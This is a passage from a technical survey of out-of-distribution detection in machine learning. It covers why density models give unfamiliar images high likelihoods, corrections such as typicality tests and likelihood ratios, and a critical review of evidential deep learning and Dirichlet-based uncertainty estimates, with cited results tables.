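and the squared length ‖z‖² of a random sample averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. The centre therefore has a log density about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) above that of a typical sample, which makes it about 10⁶⁶⁷ times denser. Yet samples practically never fall near it. They lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55.4, and the chance of one landing within 50 of the centre is less than one in ten trillion. The density falls as one moves outwards, but the volume available at distance r grows as r³⁰⁷¹, and the product of the two peaks at the shell.

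Information theory calls the region that holds nearly all the samples the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers lie outside it, in a region that is dense but almost never sampled. In support, they note that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number. They propose rejecting inputs whose density is too high as well as those whose density is too low. For a batch of M images, the test computes

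ε = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training images |

and rejects the batch if ε exceeds a threshold. To set it, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out familiar images and take the value that 99% of them stay below.

With the CIFAR-10 flow, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports good results from a more general version and concludes that the failure of plain density tests does not prove the models wrong.

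The shell in the Gaussian example does not explain why the house numbers get a higher density. Moving f(x) from the shell to the centre would add about 0.72 bits per dimension to the density score, less than the gap of 1.07, and the Gaussian part of the density was slightly lower for house numbers. A test based on the distance of f(x) from the shell rejected only 35% of batches of 25 house numbers. The typicality test does better because it uses the whole density, including the stretching term.

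The test fails when unfamiliar images have the usual density. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same log densities as faces, and ε was even smaller for the CIFAR-10 images than for new faces. With a PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothes, the test rejected 1% of batches of 25 letter images, fewer than the 5% of clothing batches it wrongly rejected. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula explains how this can happen, since a low entropy and a large KL divergence from the model can add up to the usual total.

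Needing batches is also a serious limitation for a classifier, which has to decide about one input at a time. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes existing fixes for reducing a model's output to one number or a few. It instead uses the values at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a density model built from nested sums and products. This method also works on batches.

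### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which would stand even if the model were perfect and the data had only one dimension. If an invertible function f turns x into new coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

with J again the matrix of derivatives. A mere change of units leaves the order of the densities alone, but a nonlinear change stretches some regions more than others, so it can change the order.

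On the line, one could describe each input by the share of all inputs that lie to its left. This share is uniformly distributed, so its density is 1 everywhere. The inputs 0, 2 and 10 are then equally dense, although the new number carries exactly the same information as x. More generally, take any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. In one dimension, the new coordinate

z(x) = ∫ p(t)/s(t) dt, integrated up to x

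has density s(x) at every point, so a suitable choice of s reverses the original ranking. Le Lan and Dinh prove this for any number of dimensions. With two or more, they also show that one can exchange the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests offer no way out, since they use the same log densities.

An input's density depends on the coordinates used to represent it. Le Lan and Dinh hold that the verdict on whether the input is anomalous should not, because an invertible change of coordinates neither adds nor removes information. They grant that nobody chooses coordinates to mislead a detector, but point out that cameras and image processing already transform the data in ways that few users understand. In one of their examples, a picture has many near-black pixels and a few white ones. The white pixels stand out to the eye but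 have the same density as the black ones, because the black ones are spread over a thousand times more of the colour space. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through a case in which, after a change of coordinates, ordinary data are dense exactly where the anomalies lie.

This argument shows that density alone cannot define unfamiliarity, but it doesn't explain why simple images score so highly. It also applies less directly to digital images, whose pixels take whole-number values. PixelCNN gives each such image a probability instead of a density, and relabelling the images cannot change a probability, yet the paradox still appears. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this difference between probabilities and densities, but add that the choice of how finely to divide the inputs is also arbitrary.

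### Comparing two densities

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem of coordinates, because the factor |det J| cancels. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score each input by

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is a background model and a low score marks an unfamiliar input. They train p₀ on copies of the training data in which they have replaced a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the shapes but keeps general features such as large black areas, so the contribution of those features should roughly cancel. In their PixelCNN for clothes, the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log density. The entropy cancels as well, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out: the average ratio on inputs from Q is KL(Q ‖ background) − KL(Q ‖ model).

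The AUROC for detecting digits with a model of clothes rose from 0.089 to 0.994, and for house numbers with a model of CIFAR-10 from 0.095 to 0.930. Ren and colleagues helped the method by tuning it on a third collection of unfamiliar images. It did much less well on bacterial DNA. They trained on 250-letter fragments from ten known classes of bacteria and tested on fragments that included 60 classes biologists discovered later. The AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755. That was the best result of the methods they compared, but far from reliable, and new bacteria that were genetically close to known ones tended to be the hardest to detect.

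Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor as the background model, which requires no training. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, the score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with the first term also in bits per dimension. A high score means that the model needs many bits for an image that a general-purpose compressor stores in few. The table gives AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN, and TinyImageNet contains reduced ImageNet photographs.

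| Images to detect | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
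| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction solves the well-known cases but does little for CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other classes in the same style. Even the 0.736 overstates what Glow can do, because it comes from a comparison with training images, and new CIFAR-10 photographs already reach 0.618 in that comparison. Missing new classes is a serious weakness for a classifier, which is more likely to be given an ordinary photograph of a new kind of animal than a handwritten digit. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity also strongly affects the densities of diffusion models, and adapts the correction to them.

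Every ratio also depends on a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. The guess may come from scrambled training images or from a compressor. A later section on abstaining explains why the ratio is the best possible score when the guess is exactly right.

Kim and Yoon's own fix changes the entropy of the input instead. They compare each test image with the training images, using features from a network pretrained on a large image collection. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where λ is the highest similarity found and α sets the overall strength. Less familiar images get more noise and therefore a lower density, and the usual threshold then worked on all ten pairs of collections they tried. But the method did about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. The information about what is unfamiliar must therefore come from the pretrained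 features (discussed in a later section), while the flow only measures the amount of noise.

### Following an input into noise

Diffusion models offer more than a single density value. One can run a trained model without randomness, so that each input x₀ follows one fixed path to a point of pure noise x_T. If v(x, t) is the velocity along that path, then

log p(x₀) = log p_noise(x_T) + ∫ div v(x_t, t) dt

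where the divergence, div v, measures how fast nearby paths spread apart. The hope is that unfamiliar inputs take more erratic paths, because the training data did little to determine the velocities there. Heng and colleagues had some success with this in 2024, using the speed and curvature of the paths of images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to proteins with a small molecule bound to them. The researchers withheld seven protein families from training. Log density alone ranked most of them sensibly, but it scored the carbonic anhydrases, whose bound molecules are unusually small, as more familiar than the training data, the same error as with the house numbers.

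They then measured 18 further properties of each path, such as how far it strays from a straight line and how abruptly the velocity changes. Together with the log density these make up a vector u of 19 numbers, and the score is

score(x) = log k_unfamiliar(u) − log k_familiar(u)

where each k is a smooth density fitted to examples of that kind. The AUROC for the carbonic anhydrases was 0.951. For a group of transporter proteins it was only 0.639, while standard anomaly detectors reached 0.919 using features from a separate network that predicts how tightly the molecules bind. That comparison favours the standard detectors somewhat, because Graber and colleagues report the best of five for each family.

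The paper describes the framework as unsupervised, but k_unfamiliar must be fitted to unfamiliar complexes. The good results therefore show that the paths contain useful information when such examples are available, but do not show that a model trained only on familiar data could recognize an unfamiliar input without them.

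## Evidence as a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities

Generative classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs with a density model. A network can also do this without one, by predicting a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of them. The distribution should be narrow for inputs like those in training and wide for unfamiliar ones. Computing it takes one pass through the network, as in an ordinary classifier.

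### Evidence and vacuity

The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α_k for each of the K classes. The density it gives to class probabilities p_1 to p_K is proportional to

p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

If every α_k is 1, all sets of class probabilities are equally likely. The mean probability of class k is α_k/S, where S is the sum of the α_k. For a given mean, the distribution narrows as S grows.

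*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) treats these numbers as counts. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class, and α_k = e_k + 1. The vacuity, K/S, is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. The table shows three possible outputs for three classes, with the standard deviation of the first class's probability in the last column.

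| Evidence | Dirichlet numbers | Mean | Vacuity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | (9, 2, 1) | (0.75, 0.17, 0.08) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 0.24 |
| (99, 99, 99) | (100, 100, 100) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The last two rows have the same mean, so a softmax classifier would give the same class probabilities for both. The Dirichlet parameters distinguish an input for which the network has no evidence from one for which it has conflicting evidence, like x = 0 on the line. Vacuity depends only on the sum of the parameters, so (4, 4, 4) has the same vacuity as (9, 2, 1).

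The softmax output of an ordinary classifier is exactly the mean of a Dirichlet distribution with α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit for class k, as Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. S is then the sum of the exponentials, which ordinary training leaves undetermined, so a Dirichlet network needs a different loss.

### Belief and ignorance

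The word "evidence" comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which spreads a total belief of 1 over sets of answers as well as single answers. Belief in the set {cat, dog} supports the answer being one of the two without favouring either. Belief in the set of all classes amounts to "I do not know". Subjective logic, a later formalism, links a simple version of this to the Dirichlet distribution. Belief goes either to single classes (b_k) or to the whole set (u):

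b_k = e_k / S and u = K / S, with b_1 + … + b_K + u = 1

For the evidence (8, 1, 0), the beliefs are 0.67, 0.08 and 0. The remaining 0.25 is the vacuity, the belief assigned to the whole set of classes. The Dirichlet mean divides the vacuity equally among the classes, which raises the first class's share from 0.67 to 0.75.

The theory leaves the source of the evidence open. The networks that Denœux describes compute it from the input's distances to learned reference points called prototypes. Each prototype assigns belief to its classes in proportion to exp(−γd²), where d is its distance from the input and γ sets how fast the support fades. It assigns the rest to the whole set of classes, which represents "I do not know". Far from every prototype, nearly all belief therefore goes to the whole set. With prototypes at −2 and +2 on the line and γ = ½, the exponential for the nearer prototype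 is about 10⁻¹⁴ at x = 10. In a deep network the distances are between learned features, so an unfamiliar image can still land close to a prototype. The network of Sensoy and colleagues does not use distances to prototypes. It is an ordinary network with a different last step, and how much evidence it gives an unfamiliar input depends on how its training generalizes.

### The 2018 loss

Sensoy and colleagues take the squared distance between the class probabilities and the true label, and average it over the Dirichlet distribution. If p̂_k is the mean probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the average is

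L = Σ (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ p̂_k (1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1)

The first sum is the Brier score of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. For the evidence (8, 1, 0) with the first class true:

- error: 0.25² + 0.167² + 0.083² = 0.097
- variance: (0.1875 + 0.1389 + 0.0764) / 13 = 0.031
- total: 0.128

If the second class is the true one, the error rises to 1.264 and the total to 1.295. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two logarithmic losses, the average of −log p for the true class and −log of its mean probability. They preferred the squared error because these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable training.

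This loss tolerates some evidence for wrong classes. A network may learn, for example, that a large circle is evidence for the digit 0. Some sixes contain the same circle, but if there are few of them, weakening the link may cost more on the zeros than it saves on the sixes. Sensoy and colleagues therefore add a penalty on misleading evidence:

λ_t · KL[ Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) ]

where α̃ is the list of Dirichlet numbers with the true class's number reset to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when none of the other classes has any evidence. In the example α̃ is (1, 2, 1) and the divergence is 0.265, so at full weight one unit of misleading evidence costs twice as much as the rest of the loss. With the second class true, α̃ is (9, 1, 1) and the divergence is 2.118. The weight λ_t rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. A full penalty from the start could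 drive misclassified examples to zero evidence before the network has had time to learn them.

Both parts of the loss use training examples only, and a later section examines what the loss converges to.

### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method with LeNet, a small network from the 1990s. It reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST digits, against 99.4% for the same network with softmax. On five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes it reached 83%, against 76% for softmax and 84% for the best Bayesian method they tested. As they lowered the uncertainty threshold for rejecting predictions, accuracy on the remaining predictions rose towards 100%. When they rotated an image of the digit 1, the softmax network gave confident wrong answers from about 60 degrees, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

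For unfamiliar inputs they used letters with the digit network, and the other five CIFAR-10 classes with the photograph network. In both cases the evidential network's predictions were closer to uniform than those of any other method. This supports vacuity less than it seems to, because they did not measure vacuity. To treat all methods alike, they measured the entropy of the mean class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. They also plotted it only for the unfamiliar inputs and gave no AUROC, so a network that was unsure about everything would also have done well.

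The penalty may also make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to tell apart. Where classes overlap, evidence for any class is often misleading, so the penalty removes it even if training data are plentiful. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) suspect that this is why the evidence totals in their experiments tracked how often the network misclassified each class. They found little or no such pattern in networks trained with OOD examples.

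### Prior networks

Malinin and Gales introduced that kind of training with prior networks, which learn from examples what to output for unfamiliar inputs. For a familiar input, the training target is a Dirichlet distribution sharply concentrated on the correct class. For an unfamiliar input, it is the flat Dirichlet distribution, with every parameter equal to 1.

Their 2018 paper measures the mismatch with the forward divergence, KL[target ‖ model]. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, show that this fails when classes overlap. Suppose that two classes are equally likely at some input, and the target number is 101 for the labelled class and 1 for the other. Half of the examples there have the target (101, 1) and half have (1, 101). The network can give only one answer for the input, and the two losses lead to very different ones:

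| Loss | Best single answer | Sum S |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, KL[target ‖ model] | about (0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 |
| Reverse, KL[model ‖ target] | (51, 51) | 102 |

The forward divergence is large wherever the target has density and the model has little, so the model has to cover both extremes. Prior networks allow Dirichlet parameters below 1, and here the parameters sum to less than 2, the total for the flat distribution. As a result, an ambiguous input that the training data covers well looks less familiar than an OOD one. The reverse divergence averages the target parameters instead, which correctly gives a narrow distribution around 50–50.

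Switching from the forward to the reverse loss also cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network. The 2018 version had reached 8.5% only by adding the ordinary classification loss.

Malinin and Gales also tested whether the width of the Dirichlet distribution adds information beyond the class probabilities. They added strong noise to MNIST digits in both training and testing, so that the classes overlapped, and tried to detect handwritten characters from other alphabets. Using the entropy of an ordinary network's class probabilities, the AUROC fell from 0.988 without noise to 0.584 with it. Using the differential entropy of the prior network's Dirichlet distribution, a measure of its overall spread, the AUROC stayed at 0.998. But it fell to 0.223 using mutual information, another measure of spread computed from the same distribution, so detection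 depended heavily on the choice of measure.

The main drawback is that the method needs an OOD training set. The 2018 paper used artificial images for the digit classifier and CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives AUROCs from the 2019 paper, with an ensemble of five separately trained networks for comparison. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Familiar images | OOD images in training | OOD images in the test | Ensemble | Prior network (reverse) |
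|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.578 |

The comparison favours the prior network because the ensemble had no OOD examples to learn from. The prior network still did little better than guessing in the last row. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier's limited accuracy on CIFAR-100 and an OOD training set that provided too little contrast. In practice, nobody can be sure that the training set provides the right contrast, because nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. A later section covers generating OOD examples instead of collecting them.

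### Training examples that get no evidence

The 2018 loss needs no OOD data, but it has a training problem of its own. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, proved that a network learns nothing from a training example to which it gives zero evidence. Training adjusts the logits in proportion to

∂L/∂z_k = ∂L/∂e_k × ∂e_k/∂z_k

and the second factor depends on how the network turns logits into evidence. With ReLU, it is exactly zero for any negative logit. With the exponential function, it equals the evidence itself and vanishes along with it. Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), behaves similarly for very negative logits. For instance, if all three logits are −5 and evidence is exponential, the gradient of the logarithmic loss for the true class is about −0.0045. The softmax gradient for the same logits is −0.667, some 150 times larger. Zero evidence is the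 right output for an example unlike anything the network has seen, but it stops the network from learning that example's label.

Pandey and Yu demonstrated this with four MNIST digits. LeNet with softmax soon learned all four. The evidential version, with ReLU and the squared-error loss, learned two, gave the other two zero evidence and stayed at 50% accuracy. The penalty on misleading evidence can't help the model learn such examples because it never raises the evidence for the true class, and it can push more examples to zero evidence.

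Their correction adds a term to the loss:

L_cor = −(K/S) · log e_true

where e_true is the evidence for the true class, and training treats the vacuity K/S as a constant. With exponential evidence, the gradient of this term is −K/S. It is therefore strongest, at −1, when there is no evidence, and fades as evidence accumulates. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent.

| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential, corrected |
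|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Average of −log p | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| −log of the mean probability | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The correction makes the squared-error loss usable, but it adds little to exponential evidence with a logarithmic loss, which already works well. It also barely improves detection of unfamiliar images. With house numbers as the OOD images, vacuity had an AUROC of 0.883 with the correction and 0.880 without it, compared with 0.867 for the top softmax probability of an ordinary network.

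*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) applies the correction to the true class's logit instead of its evidence, and only when that logit is negative. This form also works with other ways of computing evidence, including a new one that is exponential for negative logits and linear for positive ones, which keeps evidence from growing exponentially as logits increase. Across four image collections, it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points.

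The correction matters more when the penalty on misleading evidence is strong. Pandey and Yu found that 48,318 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had a vacuity of at least 0.99 with exponential evidence, a logarithmic loss and the penalty at its original full weight. The correction reduced this to 30. In the 2025 experiments at that weight, the uncorrected network was only 34.3% accurate, yet its expected calibration error was 1.6% because its confidence had fallen along with its accuracy. The corrected network kept an accuracy of about 70%, but its calibration error was 26.4% because it was far too unsure of its correct answers.

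## Whether evidential uncertainty measures ignorance

Evidential networks assume that the spread of the predicted Dirichlet distribution is epistemic uncertainty. If so, the spread should shrink at familiar inputs as the training set grows, and disappear in the limit. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman set out these two requirements in 2022 and argued that the usual losses do not meet them. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and colleagues then derived the exact Dirichlet distribution that many of these losses lead to, and showed that its spread does not depend on the amount of data.

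### What the loss converges to

In a common version of the loss, an example with label y contributes

L = average of −log p_y + λ · KL[ Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α₀) ]

The average runs over the predicted distribution Dir(α). Dir(α₀) is a prior, usually the flat one, and the weight λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the prediction towards it. The same input can occur with different labels, so let η_k be the true probability of class k there. Averaging over the labels replaces −log p_y with −Σ η_k log p_k. With ν = 1/λ, both terms then fit under one logarithm:

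L/λ = average of log [ Dir(p; α) / ( Dir(p; α₀) · p_1^(νη_1) × … × p_K^(νη_K) ) ]

Multiplying the Dirichlet prior by these powers of the class probabilities gives another Dirichlet density, apart from a constant factor, with parameters α₀ + νη. Up to a scale and a constant, the loss is the KL divergence between the prediction and this second distribution, so it is lowest when the two are equal:

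best α = α₀ + νη

With three classes and a flat prior, the parameters sum to 3 + ν. A weight of λ = 0.01 gives ν = 100 and a vacuity of 3/103, or 0.03. A weight of 0.1 gives ν = 10 and a vacuity of 3/13, or 0.23. These values do not depend on whether the training set has a thousand examples or a billion, and they are the same at every familiar input, whether similar examples are common or rare. An evidence value of 100 therefore reflects the choice of λ and should not be read as a count of similar examples.

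Given n labels at the same input, Bayes' rule adds a total of n to the Dirichlet parameters and uses the prior once, so the prior matters less as n grows. The evidential loss instead applies the prior again with every example. More examples therefore enlarge the data term and the prior term in the same proportion, and λ still sets the balance between them.

Strictly, the formula describes the best answer for a fully flexible network with unlimited data. But a network that memorizes a small training set ends up with the same vacuity, because the target for a single label also has parameters that sum to 3 + ν.

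The same formula distorts the estimate of noise. Shen and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty in the usual way, as the average entropy of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution. This should be zero for an input whose label is certain, but with three classes and a flat prior, the best Dirichlet distribution gives about 0.10 nats at a weight of 0.01 and 0.47 at a weight of 0.1.

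Shen and colleagues prove that several losses with different justifications are equivalent to this one on familiar inputs, including the reverse-divergence loss of prior networks and the loss of belief matching, which was derived from Bayesian inference. The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues also has a fixed target, though no simple formula describes that target. But that analysis applies the penalty to the evidence for all classes, whereas the original loss exempts the true class, as Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*. When labels are unambiguous, the original loss therefore keeps falling as the evidence for the true class grows, whether there are ten examples or ten million, so vacuity does not measure the amount of data in this case either.

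Bengs and colleagues had found part of this result in 2022. Shen and colleagues describe three theorems from that work. Without a penalty, the predicted distribution collapses to a single point. If the penalty's weight is too large, the distribution never narrows to a point, even with unlimited data. If the weight is too small, uncertainty doesn't fall steadily as data accumulate. Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of the last two theorems take the differential entropy of a single point to be zero. It is actually minus infinity: a uniform distribution of width w has entropy log w, which falls without limit as w shrinks to zero. With this corrected, the third theorem no longer holds, but the second holds in a stronger form, since the formula shows that the distribution keeps its width for any positive weight.

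### Experiments with more data and other weights

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training evidential networks on image sets of increasing size. Accuracy on new images rose, but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They measured it by mutual information, the entropy of the mean class probabilities minus the average entropy. In a separate test, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, as the formula predicts.

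They also varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect four kinds of unfamiliar images. Smaller values generally worked better. This makes sense if the aim is just to push the evidence for familiar images as high as possible, but it would be strange if λ expressed a considered belief about how much each label should count.

A fixed target does less harm when the task is to detect the classifier's mistakes. That task uses the mean class probabilities, which still approach the true ones when ν is large. All nine methods that Shen and colleagues compared detected errors on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91.

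### Evidence as energy

Shen and colleagues propose that these methods are really energy-based detectors. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits, and joint energy models use the same quantity to define a density. One energy-based detector, published in 2020, trains a classifier with two additional penalties, one for familiar inputs whose energy is above a chosen level and one for unfamiliar inputs whose energy is below a second, higher level.

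If a network computes its Dirichlet parameters as exponentials of the logits, the energy is −log S, where S is the sum of the parameters. Training a prior network pushes S towards roughly ν for familiar inputs and K for the unfamiliar examples in its training set. The corresponding energies are −log ν and −log K, so both methods have almost the same target.

In support of this reading, Shen and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet loss with the squared distance between log α and the logarithm of its target. Detection was about as good as before, so the results depend little on the Dirichlet theory behind the loss.

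The comparison is looser for networks trained without unfamiliar examples, because nothing in their loss lowers S away from the data. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on three clusters of points in a plane, belief matching could not tell the clusters from the empty space around them, but methods that used unfamiliar examples or a density model could. On photographs, however, belief matching trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.975. A likely reason, which Pearce and colleagues gave for softmax, is that unfamiliar photographs tend to activate a trained network's features weakly, in which case the detection would be due to the features rather than the loss.

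Training on unfamiliar examples did not guarantee good results on photographs either. In the same comparison, the prior network scored 0.726 on house numbers, whereas Malinin and Gales had reported 0.982. Shen and colleagues traced much of the difference to batch normalization, and detection improved when they removed it.

### What single labels cannot reveal

In 2023 Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that practically no other loss would solve this problem. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and the Brier score is proper in this sense for class probabilities. Bengs and colleagues extended the definition to distributions over class probabilities and concluded that practically no loss satisfies it.

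The reason is visible in the form of loss that they studied. Let Q be the true distribution over class probabilities, and ℓ(k) the loss of some prediction when the label turns out to be k. Then

expected loss = average over Q of Σ p_k ℓ(k) = Σ (mean of p_k under Q) · ℓ(k)

Only the mean of Q affects the result. Suppose we know that one coin is fair, and that another is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. We know much less about the second coin, yet a single toss comes up heads half the time in both cases. No score based on one toss can therefore reward a forecaster for describing both situations correctly. Two tosses of the same coin would help, since the second coin always gives the same result twice, but most training sets contain only one label per input.

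Shen and colleagues reply that the result has limited scope, because evidential methods minimize a divergence from a target distribution, and Bengs and colleagues analysed a different form of loss. This reply is convincing when the target comes from something other than the labels, but less so for the standard losses, which are averages over single labels even when they can be rewritten as divergences. The data determine the mean of their targets, and λ determines the width.

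### Comparison with retraining

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference for judging measures of ignorance. If we drew many new training sets of the same size and trained an ordinary classifier on each, the predictions for a given input would vary. The distribution of those predictions is the reference that an evidential network should reproduce. It narrows at familiar inputs as training sets grow, provided that the classifier can learn the true probabilities.

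They prove that evidential losses generally do not lead to this reference:

- If the loss is −log of the mean probability, with no penalty, the width is undetermined. The parameters (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) have the same mean and therefore the same loss.
- If the loss is the average of −log p, with no penalty, a distribution with no width at all minimizes it.
- With a penalty, λ fixes a total amount of uncertainty for the training examples. For some values of λ, the result must differ from the reference.

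The last theorem is fairly weak, since a well-chosen λ might still work. The formula of Shen and colleagues largely rules this out, because a single λ gives the same evidence total everywhere, while the right width depends on the input and the size of the training set.

Jürgens and colleagues also ran a simulation with two classes and one input variable. Training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the first class followed a sine curve between 0.5 and 0.9. They approximated the reference by retraining a small network 100 times, with 100, 500 or 1,000 examples each time. Minimizing the average of −log p without a penalty gave bands that were far too narrow. Adding a penalty with λ from 0.001 to 0.5 widened the bands, but they still did not match the reference, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, where there were no data. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000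 examples with −log of the mean probability and no penalty, the Dirichlet parameters differed widely from run to run.

Jürgens and colleagues do not present the reference as the true epistemic uncertainty. It depends on the architecture, the loss and the training procedure, and it misses errors that every retrained classifier shares. On the line, suppose that retraining yields the formula 1/(1 + exp(−sx)) with slopes s between 3 and 5. At x = 10, all of these classifiers give the right-hand class a probability within 10⁻¹³ of 1. The reference is then extremely narrow where the data provide almost no information. An evidential network that reported high vacuity there would differ from the reference, but it would represent the uncertainty better.

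### Rankings without a scale

Jürgens and colleagues themselves offer a defence of evidential methods, which is that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that they score higher than familiar ones. The scores need no absolute meaning, so a method can detect well even though its uncertainty never vanishes, and the objection that λ sets the scale does not apply to detection. In practice one would choose a cut-off from the scores of held-out familiar inputs, without having to interpret a vacuity of 0.23.

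But the defence does not explain why the ranking should be right. At the optimum, vacuity is the same at all familiar inputs, so it cannot show which of them the training data cover poorly. The loss also does not constrain the network's output on inputs that never occur in training. Whether the network assigns them less evidence depends on how it generalizes, and users can check this only on the unfamiliar inputs they have.

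### Distilling an ensemble

Shen and colleagues locate the underlying problem in the use of a single network. If several networks could have resulted from the training data, their disagreement is a natural measure of what the data leave open. A later section covers such ensembles. Running all of them for every input is slow, but a single evidential network can learn to imitate their spread. This is known as distillation, and it has three steps:

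1. Train M classifiers that differ in some random way.
2. Record the class probabilities that each of them gives for every training input.
3. Train one network to predict, for each input, the Dirichlet distribution under which the M recorded sets of probabilities are most likely.

The last step minimizes the forward divergence. That loss worked badly for prior networks when classes overlapped, but here the targets are the predictions of real classifiers, which can all be 50–50 for an ambiguous input.

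The classifiers can differ because they start from different random weights, as in the original ensemble version from 2020, or because dropout switches off random units of one network. Shen and colleagues add a bootstrap version that trains 100 classifiers, each on a different random 80% of the training data. The distilled network's uncertainty then fell steadily as the training set grew, which did not happen with the other losses. Shen and colleagues leave a formal proof to future work.

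Detection results were mixed. The table gives AUROCs from their comparison, with mutual information as the score.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.874 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| Squared-error loss of 2018 | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.687 | 0.737 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.958 | 0.890 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
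| Distilled dropout | 0.891 | 0.839 | 0.621 | 0.715 |

The bootstrap version reached 0.972 and 0.896 on the two CIFAR-10 tests, about the same as the best of the other methods. The distilled ensemble had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100. Distillation can only pass on the disagreement that the original classifiers show. Distilled dropout was usually worse than the ordinary evidential losses, and its AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was 0.316, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

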